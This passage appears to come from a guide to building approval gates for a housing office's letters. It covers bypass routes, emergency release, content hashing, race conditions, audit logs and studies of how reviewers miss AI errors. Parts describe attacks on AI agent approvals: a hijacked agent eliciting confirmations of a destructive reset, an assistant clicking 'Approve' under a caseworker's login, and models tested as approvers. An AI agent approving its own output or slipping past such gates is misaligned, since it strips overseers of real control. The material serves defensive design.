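A workflow engine runs a task in steps and stores its progress, so the task can stop for days and then continue. In an example from Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a program checks that the amount of an expense claim is positive, reports that the claim is awaiting approval, and calls `waitForApproval` with a limit of seven days. After approval, it processes the claim. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24, which would help the office when the only authorised caseworker is away.

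The engine controls only the tasks that run through it, so the office would still need to restrict the contractor's key. The sample code also relies on client-side enforcement for the approver's identity. On the sample approval page, the browser supplies the approver's name, which is always "admin", and the server function accepts whatever name it receives. Unless the developer adds a check, anyone who can call that function can approve as someone else. The example for several approvers refuses a second approval from the same user, but it also relies on the name in the request, so one person could approve twice by using two names.

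Approval requests can also expire. The time-limit example stops the program if no approval has come back, but the basic example doesn't check for this. The time-limit example implies that the function returns nothing after seven days instead of raising an error. If so, the basic example will process a claim that nobody approved.

Cloudflare also describes a way to pause AI-written code before it uses a tool. The developer marks the tools that need approval. In the sample, only creating a GitHub issue needs approval, out of all the tools on that connection. For letters, requiring approval by default and listing the exceptions would be safer, because a new kind of letter would then wait until someone had decided how to treat it.

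### Finding the other routes

The office should begin its inventory of release routes by asking the contractor for a list of every account and key that can order a letter. Next, it can search for the programs that use those credentials and for database accounts that can change letters. It should also ask caseworkers what they do when the system is down, since a code search won't find letters pasted into emails.

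| Route | How an unapproved letter gets out | How to close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API calls | A script calls the send command without using the screen | Check every call in the dispatch service |
| Bulk imports | Someone uploads corrected letters already marked "approved" | Let imports create drafts only |
| Scheduled jobs | The nightly job sends everything not yet printed | Have the job pass letter numbers to the dispatch service |
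| Retries | A program resends a letter whose text has since changed | Retry only from the sending queue, with the same number and text |
| Administrator tools | A support tool marks a letter as released and sends it | Remove the command and keep the database constraint |
| Older integrations | The debt-recovery system has its own contractor key | Cancel the key and send its letters through the dispatch service |
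| Copying by hand | A caseworker pastes a draft into an email or the contractor's website | Restrict the website accounts and make approval quicker |

The inventory will probably miss something. When the office cancels the old key, any forgotten program that depends on it will stop sending letters, and someone will notice. It is therefore best to cancel the key on a quiet day when the programmers are available. Copying by hand is the one route that software can't fully close, because anyone who can read a draft can retype it.

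### Why staff go around gates

Hospitals have had this problem with barcode systems for giving medicines. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the computer gives a warning if either doesn't match the order. The nurse can override a warning or a failed scan by giving a reason. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues observed nurses, interviewed staff and analysed override logs to study how five American hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006.

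"Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems" describes 15 kinds of workaround in hospitals. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs and equipment carts, or wore them on their belts, so that they could scan a barcode without going to the patient's bed. When a dose came in several packets, some scanned one packet several times. Some hospitals required a second nurse to confirm high-risk medicines, and the second nurse sometimes did so without looking at the medicine. The computer then recorded a scan or confirmation, but nobody had made the check.

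Nurses also overrode the system for 10.3% of the roughly 308,000 doses in one month's log from four of the hospitals. For more than three-quarters of these overrides, they said the barcode would not scan. Their explanations may not always have been accurate, but Koppel and colleagues found many real obstacles among the 31 causes they identified. Some barcodes were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them, batteries failed, and some carts didn't fit through the doors of patients' rooms.

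Despite the workarounds, 23,828 alerts over a year apparently led staff at those four hospitals to switch to a different medicine or patient. The researchers did not measure how much harm the workarounds caused. They concluded that following a safety rule should, with rare exceptions, be easier than working around it, and that telling staff to "do it right" is not enough.

The study's equipment is now old, but a 2021 newsletter article, Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast*, cites a later observational study that found barcode problems were still widespread. The article also includes an anecdote about a nurse who found a smudged label on a medicine and copied the label from the ordering system.

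A caseworker might also bypass the approval gate if the review screen takes a minute to load each file, or if the only person who can approve refusals is on holiday. He might paste the letter into an email, or a colleague might leave her session open so that others can click "Approve" in her name. The office needs to stop both, but it should also fix the slow screen and authorise a second approver, or staff will look for another way to get the letter out.

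### Emergency release

The hospital figures show the risk of making emergency release too easy. At an override rate of 10.3%, the office would send about 1,030 letters a month this way, and emergency release would become routine.

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example reports the carbon monoxide leak at 11 p.m., when no caseworker is on duty to approve the warning. The duty manager signs in with her own account, selects the notice and gives a reason. The service stores an emergency record with her name, the reason, the exact text and the time. The record permits one extra move, from "in review" to "released", for that notice only. Her authorisation expires after 30 minutes if she doesn't use it. The drafting program must not be able to create such a record.

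The service also puts the notice in a review queue for the next morning. A caseworker who had no part in the decision checks the address and wording against the engineer's report. If the notice names the wrong block, he arranges a correction at once, though by then people may have spent the night in danger. If the review isn't finished by noon, the service alerts the head of the office.

The reason for an emergency release should come from a short list, with room for an explanation. In the hospitals, the stated reasons helped the researchers find the causes of workarounds. If "approver absent" is the reason given for half the office's emergency releases, the office needs another approver.

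The emergency route also has to work when the approval database is down. For example, the contractor can agree to accept an urgent notice by phone from either of two named managers, after calling the manager back on a number he already has. The manager fills in a paper form and enters it in the system later.

### Requests that the service must refuse

MITRE recommends that testers record and modify an active session, and test how software behaves when they introduce faults. The office can do this on a test copy of the system, connected to a test account at the contractor. At a minimum, it should attempt the following:

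- release a draft, a rejected letter and a letter still in review by sending requests directly to the server;
- release a letter whose approval has expired, or whose text changed after approval;
- create an approval, and then send a letter, using the drafting program's account;
- mark a letter as released directly in the database, without an approval number;
- put an unapproved letter in the nightly job's list;
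- send a letter with the cancelled key;
- release an approved letter while the approval database is switched off;
- use an emergency authorisation after it has expired, or for a different letter.

For each test, the office should confirm that the contractor's test account received nothing. An error message doesn't prove that nothing was sent, because a program can send a letter and then fail while saving the result. The office should also send one properly approved letter and check that it arrives exactly once, since a service that refused everything would pass all the other tests. The tests should run automatically before every change to the dispatch service goes live.

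### Comparing posted letters with approvals

Tests cover only the routes that someone thought of. To find the rest, the office can compare the letters the contractor posted with its own approval records, a procedure called *reconciliation*. A small program with read-only access does this every morning. It counts a letter as matched if an approval for the same number and text was valid when the letter went out. The time matters because someone can add an approval afterwards. Some nurses in the barcode study gave medicines without scanning them and filled in the record later, so the system could not warn them of a mismatch.

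Suppose that in the first month the office leaves the old contractor key working while programmers move the other programs to the dispatch service. The contractor posts 10,000 letters, and 9,800 of them match an approval, so coverage is 98%. The other 200 come to nine or ten per working day, few enough for someone to trace each morning using the account or key, the time and the office's own logs.

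The nightly job sent 96 of them, and the debt-recovery system sent 43. Another 38 came from a bulk import of corrected letters, and 12 from an administrator's support tool. Caseworkers entered nine by hand on the contractor's website. The last two were emergency releases with complete records. These releases are legitimate but still count as outside the gate.

Moving the nightly job to the dispatch service would deal with nearly half the total. Once the programmers have also moved the debt-recovery system, the import and the support tool, the office can cancel the old key. If volumes stayed the same, only 11 letters would be unmatched the next month. The office should still read the 198 letters that went out without approval or an emergency record, since some may contain errors it can correct.

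The comparison also finds approved letters that the contractor never posted. Without it, the office could believe it had told Ms Novak about her new allowance while she was still waiting to hear.

Reconciliation finds problems only after the letters have gone, and a faulty job could send thousands overnight. Normal volume is about 480 letters per working day, so the office should also ask the contractor to hold anything above, say, 700 a day until someone confirms the order by phone. OWASP recommends such rate limits to reduce damage, but notes that they don't prevent the underlying fault.

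A letter that a caseworker prints in the office and drops in a postbox appears in neither list. The office may learn of it only when the recipient replies, so staff who open incoming post should report any reply to a letter the system has no record of sending.

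## Tying each approval to a person, a version and a use

At 9:42 one morning a caseworker, Jan Horak, approves version 7 of Ms Novak's letter, which correctly gives her allowance as €412. The service sets the letter's "approved" field to "true". In the afternoon a programmer corrects a template, and a program redrafts every letter that uses it. Version 8 of Ms Novak's letter gives the allowance as €214. The field is still "true", so the evening dispatch sends version 8.

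The office's rule that any edit cancels the approval should have prevented this, but the redrafting program wrote the new text straight into the database without changing the approval field. Adding a version number to the approval helps only if every program that changes the text also raises the number. Identifying the approved letter by its content is safer. The approval should also record who gave it, when and for what purpose, which a true-or-false field can't hold.

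### Hashing the letter

A *cryptographic hash* is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash, produces a 64-character code. The same file always produces the same code, and even a small change to the file produces a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Two different files could in principle share a code, but nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256.

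When Horak clicks "Approve", the service computes a hash of everything he is approving:

```
content_hash = SHA256(canonical form of:
    letter number, final PDF, attachments,
    recipient's name and address, channel, use)
```

The service stores the hash in the approval record. At release, it recalculates the hash from the files it is about to send and the destination address. It blocks the release if the two hashes differ, as they would for version 8.

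The hash should include the address because a correct letter sent to Ms Novak's former partner would disclose her income. It should also include the channel because a letter that is fine in a sealed envelope may not be fine in an email to a shared inbox. The use is what the approval is for, such as one notice of a new allowance.

A *canonical form* is a single fixed way of writing the fields down. Without one, a harmless difference in spacing or order would change the hash. Simply joining the fields can also give two different letters the same hash, because "Flat 1" followed by "12 Mill Road" is the same string as "Flat 11" followed by "2 Mill Road". *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway for AI agents that avoids these problems by converting the fields to a canonical form defined by a published standard before applying SHA-256.

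The hash has to cover every file that goes in the envelope. If the contractor adds a leaflet on appeal rights from its own folder, someone can change the leaflet without changing the hash of the letter. Software releases have the same problem, and *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) proposes tying an approval to the contents of all the project files that a release is set up to read.

The drawback is that any change, even a corrected postcode, requires a new approval. If 3% of letters change between approval and dispatch, caseworkers have 300 more letters a month to read, costing €900 at the earlier figure of €3 each. The office could reduce this by leaving a field out of the hash and limiting how much it can change, for example by letting the letter's date move by up to three days. But if the appeal deadline runs from that date, changing the date would make the printed deadline wrong,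 so the office should set both before approval.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

EU payment law applies the same idea to money. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the code a customer generates when authenticating an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and the payment firm must make the payer aware of both. Changing either one invalidates the code, so a code for €50 to a plumber can't authorise €500 to the plumber or €50 to someone else. This requirement is called *dynamic linking*. Under Article 4, the firm may accept each code only once.

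The regulation doesn't prescribe a technique. The European Banking Authority has confirmed, for instance, that firms don't have to compute the code on the payer's device. But Article 5 also requires firms to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information they display to the payer, and a hash alone can't do that.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Someone asked the European Banking Authority how this could work when a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. A hash can cover a list of any length, so the technical side is manageable, but getting a person to check thousands of payees is much harder.

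The EU plans to replace the directive behind these rules. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, most of the new provisions will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### Stale approvals

A letter can still change after the dispatch service has checked it. Suppose the service compares the hashes, finds that they match, and sends the letter a tenth of a second later. If another program replaces the address in between, the letter goes to the wrong person. MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* (CWE-367) describes this weakness, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

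Shortening the gap between the check and the release makes an attack harder but, as MITRE notes, does not fix the problem. The dispatch service's transaction fixes it by locking the letter before the check and making the check and the release *atomic*, so that no other program can change the letter between them. The service should compute the hash from the copy it places in the sending queue, and whatever takes letters from the queue must send that copy without rebuilding it from the database.

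The approval itself needs the same protection. If two jobs pick up Ms Novak's letter at the same moment, each could look up the approval and find it unused. A bug that GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* lists from July 2026 worked this way. A login library looked up a code and deleted it in two separate steps, so two simultaneous requests could both redeem it. A single database command avoids the gap:

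```
UPDATE approvals SET used_at = now()
WHERE id = 90177
  AND used_at IS NULL
  AND withdrawn_at IS NULL
  AND expires_at > now()
```

The first job to run this command changes one row and continues, while the second changes none and has to stop. The command runs inside the release transaction, so the approval remains usable if a later step fails.

An approval can also go stale when the letter hasn't changed. Suppose Ms Novak reports another rent change at noon. The hash of the approved letter still matches in the evening, but €412 is no longer right. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves an invoice and then blocks the vendor, and proposes that such a change should invalidate the approval. The office can do the same by storing the case file's revision number in the approval record and refusing release if the number has changed. The revision number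 should count only changes to facts that affect letters, such as rent, income and address, so that a new phone number doesn't send a correct letter back for review.

Letting approvals expire guards against changes that nobody has entered in the file yet. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends a limited period that does not disrupt normal work. A Microsoft sample policy for AI agents requires two approvals and sets a 30-minute timeout, which would be too short for a letter approved in the morning for the evening post. If approvals expired at the end of the day and the dispatch service failed one evening, about 480 letters would need new approvals the next morning, and caseworkers who had read them the day before would probably not read them again. Two working days would be a more sensible limit for ordinary letters.

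### A full approval record

The record for version 7 of Ms Novak's letter could look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Approval number | 90177 | Links the released letter to its approval |
| Letter and version | 48213, version 7 | Lets staff find the text |
| Content hash | 7d1e…c40a | Detects any change to the content, recipient, channel or use |
| Recipient and channel | Ms Novak, home address, post | Shows staff what the hash covers |
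| Use | Notice of new allowance, to send once | Stops reuse for another purpose |
| Case file revision | 31 | Detects new facts |
| Requested by | Drafting program, after a rent change | Lets the service refuse self-approval |
| Approver | Jan Horak, staff number 2207 | Names one person, taken from his login |
| Authentication | Passkey, 9:41 | Shows how and when he proved his identity |
| Meaning | "I checked the amount and deadline against the file" | States what he takes responsibility for |
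| Approved at | 5 October 2026, 9:42 | Uses the server's clock |
| Expires at | 7 October 2026, 9:42 | Limits how long the approval lasts |
| Review screen version | 5.2 | Helps staff reconstruct what he saw |
| Used at, withdrawn at | Empty | The service fills one in when it releases the letter or someone withdraws the approval |

The office must keep the PDF as well, because nobody can turn a hash back into a letter. The PDF contains personal data, so it needs a retention period and limits on who can open it.

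### Signatures under 21 CFR Part 11

Many of these fields have a precedent in American drug regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually called 21 CFR Part 11, governs electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration rules. Each signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The meaning matters in the housing office too, because if Horak checked only the grammar, the record should not suggest that he also checked the allowance.

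Part 11 also requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can use "ordinary means" to cut out or copy the signature and falsify another record. A content hash protected against alteration is one way to provide this link, though Part 11 doesn't prescribe hashing. Systems must also check that users have the authority to sign and, "as appropriate", enforce the permitted order of steps. In the office, the five letter states enforce that order.

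Part 11 does not apply to housing letters, but it is a good checklist for an approval record, except that it has no rule against people approving their own work.

### The person behind the approval

To stop staff from approving letters in a colleague's open session, the office can require them to authenticate again for each approval, for example with a *passkey*, a cryptographic key that the user unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. At five seconds a letter, this would take about 14 hours of staff time a month. Part 11 lets people who sign several records in one continuous session use all parts of their signature, such as a user name and password, for the first record only. For each later record, they must use at least one part that only they can use.

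Another option is to log people out when they are inactive. The EU payment rules allow at most five minutes without activity after a payer logs in to an account. In the office, that limit would log out a caseworker who spends six minutes reading a complicated file. OWASP also advises making approval look different from logging in, because otherwise a fake login page could trick someone into approving a transaction.

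*Separation of duties* means that no one person can both request an action and approve it. The service compares the approver with the person who requested the letter and with everyone who edited it. This makes it harder for one dishonest caseworker to send a fraudulent letter, but it also makes more work for honest ones. If Horak corrects €214 to €412, he becomes an editor, and someone else has to approve the letter. In the earlier example, caseworkers correct or wrongly change up to 415 letters a month. Having a second person read them all would cost about €1,245 and might not catch more errors. Some caseworkers might also leave a small mistake alone to avoid involving a colleague. The office could therefore limit the rule to refusals, repayment demands and letters where someone changed an amount.

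An AI agent that works for a caseworker needs a separate account that can't approve anything. If Horak's assistant runs in his browser under his login, it could click "Approve", and the service would record the approval as his. The service should record both the agent and the person it acts for. Asking for confirmation in the agent's chat isn't enough. Kodathala and colleagues cite a test in which an agent asked twice for confirmation of a destructive reset, and the stranger who had requested the reset gave both answers. Their criterion is that taking control of the agent must not be enough to produce an approval. A separate account meets it only if the agent also can't access Horak's login or passkey. The office will have more accounts to manage, and Horak will have to approve letters that he might have liked to delegate.

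Bulk approval weakens the link between a reviewer and each letter. If 2,000 letters announce the same rent adjustment and there is no batch limit, one click could release them all. With a limit of 20 letters, the office needs 100 approvals, and the screen can list each letter's name, address and amount so that the reviewer can remove any that look wrong. The service should still store a separate hash for each letter, so that changing one doesn't invalidate the other 19. Refusals and repayment demands need individual approval because each depends on its own file. These restrictions slow the work, and staff facing a backlog will ask for a higher limit.

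### What the reviewer saw

The hash proves which version Horak approved, but it doesn't prove that his screen displayed that version. He might have opened version 7 and left the tab open while a program created version 8. If the browser sends only "approve letter 48213", the server will hash version 8 and record his approval of a version he has never seen. The screen should therefore send the hash of the version it loaded, and the server should reject the approval if a newer version exists. The review screen might also leave out an attachment, or show the full text on a web page when the PDF cuts off the last line.

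Sending the hash does not help if the screen shows something other than what is being approved. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how signers in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a malicious transaction while their screens displayed a legitimate one. A passkey would not have solved this problem, because it signs data without displaying it.

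One safeguard is *independent rendering*, in which a separate program that the drafting system can't influence displays the content before approval. The FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation* (2020) describes a version for payments. The service sends the user the transaction details it holds, and the user's response counts only for that transaction. For the office, a small program could open the exact PDF waiting to be sent and show its pages next to the recipient and channel. An AI-written summary should not replace the pages.

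Some evidence suggests this helps against deception by AI agents. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a browser that reconstructs the approval message from the pending action, displays it where the web page can't alter it, and checks the action again before carrying it out. No attack succeeded with this protection in their 24 test scenarios, but the approvers were simulated. Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read a card produced by trusted software. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Neither study shows how many errors a caseworker would catch.

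Independent rendering may not require a second device. In the experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, confirming on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the same computer. The phone would matter more if an attacker controlled the whole computer. At ten seconds a letter, a second display would take about 28 hours a month. Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, object that such schemes make users process the same information twice and rely on them unnecessarily for security. The office could reserve the second display for letters that demand or refuse money.

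Even an accurate display doesn't ensure a good decision. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) states that strong customer authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that criminals increasingly manipulate payers. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) reports that such manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), it was the main type of credit transfer fraud in nearly all reporting countries. A victim may see the right amount and payee and still approve the payment because a criminal has given a convincing reason for it. Nobody is deceiving Horak in this way, but he too can see an accurate display of €214 and approve it.

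### What an audit log can prove

An *audit log* lists who did what in a system, in chronological order. Part 11 requires computer-generated, time-stamped logs in which later changes do not hide earlier entries. If a recipient disputes what the office sent, or Horak denies approving it, the office can use its log to show that someone using Horak's account and passkey approved a letter with a particular hash at 9:42, and that the service released the same letter at 18:00.

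Anyone who can edit the log can falsify it. To make tampering visible, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501, so he has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. The office can send the latest hash to an outside auditor each evening, so that a rewritten log will no longer match the auditor's copy. This reveals changes to old entries but doesn't stop the service from recording something false.

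A signature from Horak's passkey is stronger evidence than a record written by the service, because an outsider can verify the signature with Horak's public key. Kodathala and colleagues concluded from the documentation of ten systems for running AI agents that none produced an approval record a third party could verify. Even a valid signature shows only that someone used the passkey, and that could have been a colleague if Horak shared his PIN.

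A log also can't show that it is complete, because letters that bypass the service leave no entry.

The log also can't prove that Horak read the letter. If he approved five pages three seconds after opening them, the times are good evidence that he didn't. But if he had the letter open for four minutes, he may have read it carefully or been on the phone.

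## What reviewers catch in experiments

The office's log cannot show how many errors Jan Horak misses, because nobody knows in advance which letters are wrong. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer for every item, so they can count the errors people catch and the correct outputs people wrongly reject.

In most of these experiments, the AI gives advice and the person then makes a decision. With an approval gate, Horak instead receives a finished letter that goes out if he clicks "Approve". The share of wrong AI outputs also ranges from about 7% to 100% across the experiments, which makes their catch rates hard to compare.

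### Wrong advice in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and placed them in BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct to give it credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

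*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports how accurately readers categorized mammograms when given a suggested category. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% in the 12 cases where it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and even very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

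These figures compare cases where the suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. The 80% would probably have been lower without the correct suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers.

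A system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 screening cases with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that with the AI, readers also looked at these images less often and for less time. Skitka found the same kind of omission error among students on a flight simulator.

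*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* examines false alarms. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups are small, but the pattern by experience is similar to the one in mammography.

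As on the flight simulator, people can do better overall with an aid and still miss many of its errors. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse.

### Better on average, worse where the AI is wrong

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on the same questions. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 people recruited online. Raters decided, for example, whether a factual answer was correct, whether an AI was being deceptive, or whether a plan for an AI agent was unsafe. At least three people answered each item with each form of assistance and at least three without any, and the researchers used the most common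 answer.

In one form of assistance, raters saw up to three candidate answers from the language model Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. Sonnet alone answered 34.7% of the questions wrong. On those questions, unassisted raters were right 36.7% of the time and assisted raters 20.6%. On the questions Sonnet got right, assistance raised raters' accuracy from about 76% to 84%. These effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7%.

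Of about 1,370 items that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted raters answered about 500 correctly and assisted raters only about 280, even though the overall figures were almost the same with and without assistance.

Offering raters several answers did not help much when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong. If one of the others was right, raters who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% of the time on a set about emotional understanding in conversations. The researchers had hidden the model's ranking, so raters can't have followed it.

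In another form of assistance, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater. With this help, raters' accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while their overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. Gemini often left raters little to do, filling in 96% of the parts on questions about different cultures.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole difference. The two forms of assistance used different models, so it is impossible to tell whether the method or the model mattered more. An item counts as "wrong" if the model failed it when tested alone, but the advice a rater saw may have differed from the model's answer in that test. On two of the eight question sets, the model could search for information during the solo test but not while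 advising people.

The figures still show why average accuracy is a poor guide to the catch rate. Suppose the AI is wrong on a share e of items, and raters respond as they did to Sonnet's suggestions, gaining 7.3 points where it is right and losing 16.1 where it is wrong. The change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is then

**(1 − e) × 7.3 − e × 16.1**

Overall accuracy doesn't change when the AI's error rate, e, is about 31%. At Sonnet's error rate of 34.7%, accuracy falls by 0.8 points. If the AI were wrong 7% of the time, accuracy would rise by about 5.7 points, even though people would be just as bad at noticing its mistakes.

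### Help with checking other people's documents

The assistant in the study with the best results had an error rate close to 7%. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students real debt cases from Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment for the creditor when the debtor hasn't responded, so the court has to check the creditor's papers itself. After 80 minutes of training, each student checked 12 cases against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes for each case. One requirement was that sworn evidence support the amount claimed.

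The researchers randomly gave some students an AI assistant that marked each requirement as satisfied or not, explained why, and quoted the relevant lines from the case file, with a link to the page. The assisted students were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for the others, and took about a quarter less time.

There are two kinds of error in this study. The creditor's papers can be defective, and the AI's recommendation about them can be wrong.

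The assistant helped students catch the defects. Students with it caught 17 of 18 requests for more money than the original complaint allowed, while those without it caught 11. Assisted students also caught 9 of the 11 most serious defects, such as a debt too old to sue over, compared with 8 for unassisted students. They wrongly rejected fewer cases for serious defects (9% compared with 18%) but more for excessive requests (9% compared with about 7%). Assisted students caught one fewer of the 19 defects concerning the debtor's address, a difference too small to mean much.

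The assistant's recommendations were wrong about 7% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements, and Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these mistakes. Reviewers did worse in the mammography experiment and the study with 416 raters. But students also followed some wrong recommendations on points that the unassisted group had judged correctly, and they sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. If they caught a little over half of its mistakes, their final accuracy implies that they rejected about 3% of its correct recommendations.

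AI help had a different result in a study of errors in published research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science article, find errors in its code or data, and suggest further tests. Some teams worked without AI, and some used ChatGPT as they wished. A third group had to leave the work to ChatGPT without reading the article or code themselves.

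Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors, meaning errors that could affect the article's claims. Assisted teams, which used ChatGPT as they wished, found 0.74, and teams that left the work to ChatGPT found 0.23. The assisted teams found more minor errors than the teams without AI, 1.40 compared with 1.00, but the difference could be due to chance. The study found no evidence that using AI made teams report more false errors.

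The reason isn't clear. Among the assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more found more errors, if anything, so it doesn't seem to have distracted people from reading the code. The events took place in 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Current models are much better at working with code, so a repeat today could give a different result.

The tasks also differed. The law students answered seven specific questions with the relevant page one click away, while the researchers had to look for unknown mistakes in someone else's code and data. The housing office would probably get better results by asking a caseworker whether the allowance matches the file than by asking whether the letter is all right.

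### Noticing an error and correcting it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated every video by themselves. Then they saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, stated how far they agreed on a five-point scale, and could change their own rating.

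The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but did not say that they had planted errors. The analysis compares 26 planted errors with 80 correct scores, so about a quarter of the scores were wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 5.

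Some of these misses may have been differences of opinion. The experts often disagreed in their ratings, and a single researcher decided the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments. The researchers did exclude planted errors if expert opinion on them was unclear or if nobody could verify them from the video.

The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases where they saw a planted error, and in 17% where the AI's score was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without revising their ratings. In this experiment, that was often the right response, since an expert who had rated a video 4 and disagreed with a planted 1 made no mistake by keeping the 4. At an approval gate, however, the AI's version goes out unless the reviewer intervenes, so an error the reviewer notices but leaves alone still reaches the recipient.

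An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers shows how incomplete corrections can be. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher one student's exercise, a list marking its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI. The teachers then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

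When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too generous, the average errors were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

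For a gate, the error left after review matters more than the label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. On average, teachers removed only about half of that error when the grade was too harsh, and less when it was too generous, even though the list of correct answers made the right grade easy to work out. Some may have had reasons not to just count correct answers, since several mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances in their comments.

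The reason for the label's effect is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the teachers' belief that the AI was competent. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, even when the grade was too harsh. They gave these ratings after choosing their own grade.

To correct a wrong letter, the caseworker has to notice the error, decide to act and make the right change. Suppose Horak notices 60% of wrong letters and acts on 75% of those. His catch rate is 45%, and some of his changes may still leave the letter wrong. In the earlier experiment, 2,784 annotators corrected an AI less often when doing so took more effort, which suggests that reviewers can notice an error and still not act on it.

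### What makes an error easier to catch

Errors seem easier to catch when checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. In the default-judgment study, students with the assistant made 62% fewer mistakes about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. Both are single facts that can be hard to find in a file averaging 55 pages but are quick to confirm once someone points to the page. Mistakes fell by only 5% on the requirement to compare the creditor's request with the complaint, which students could already do without a long search.

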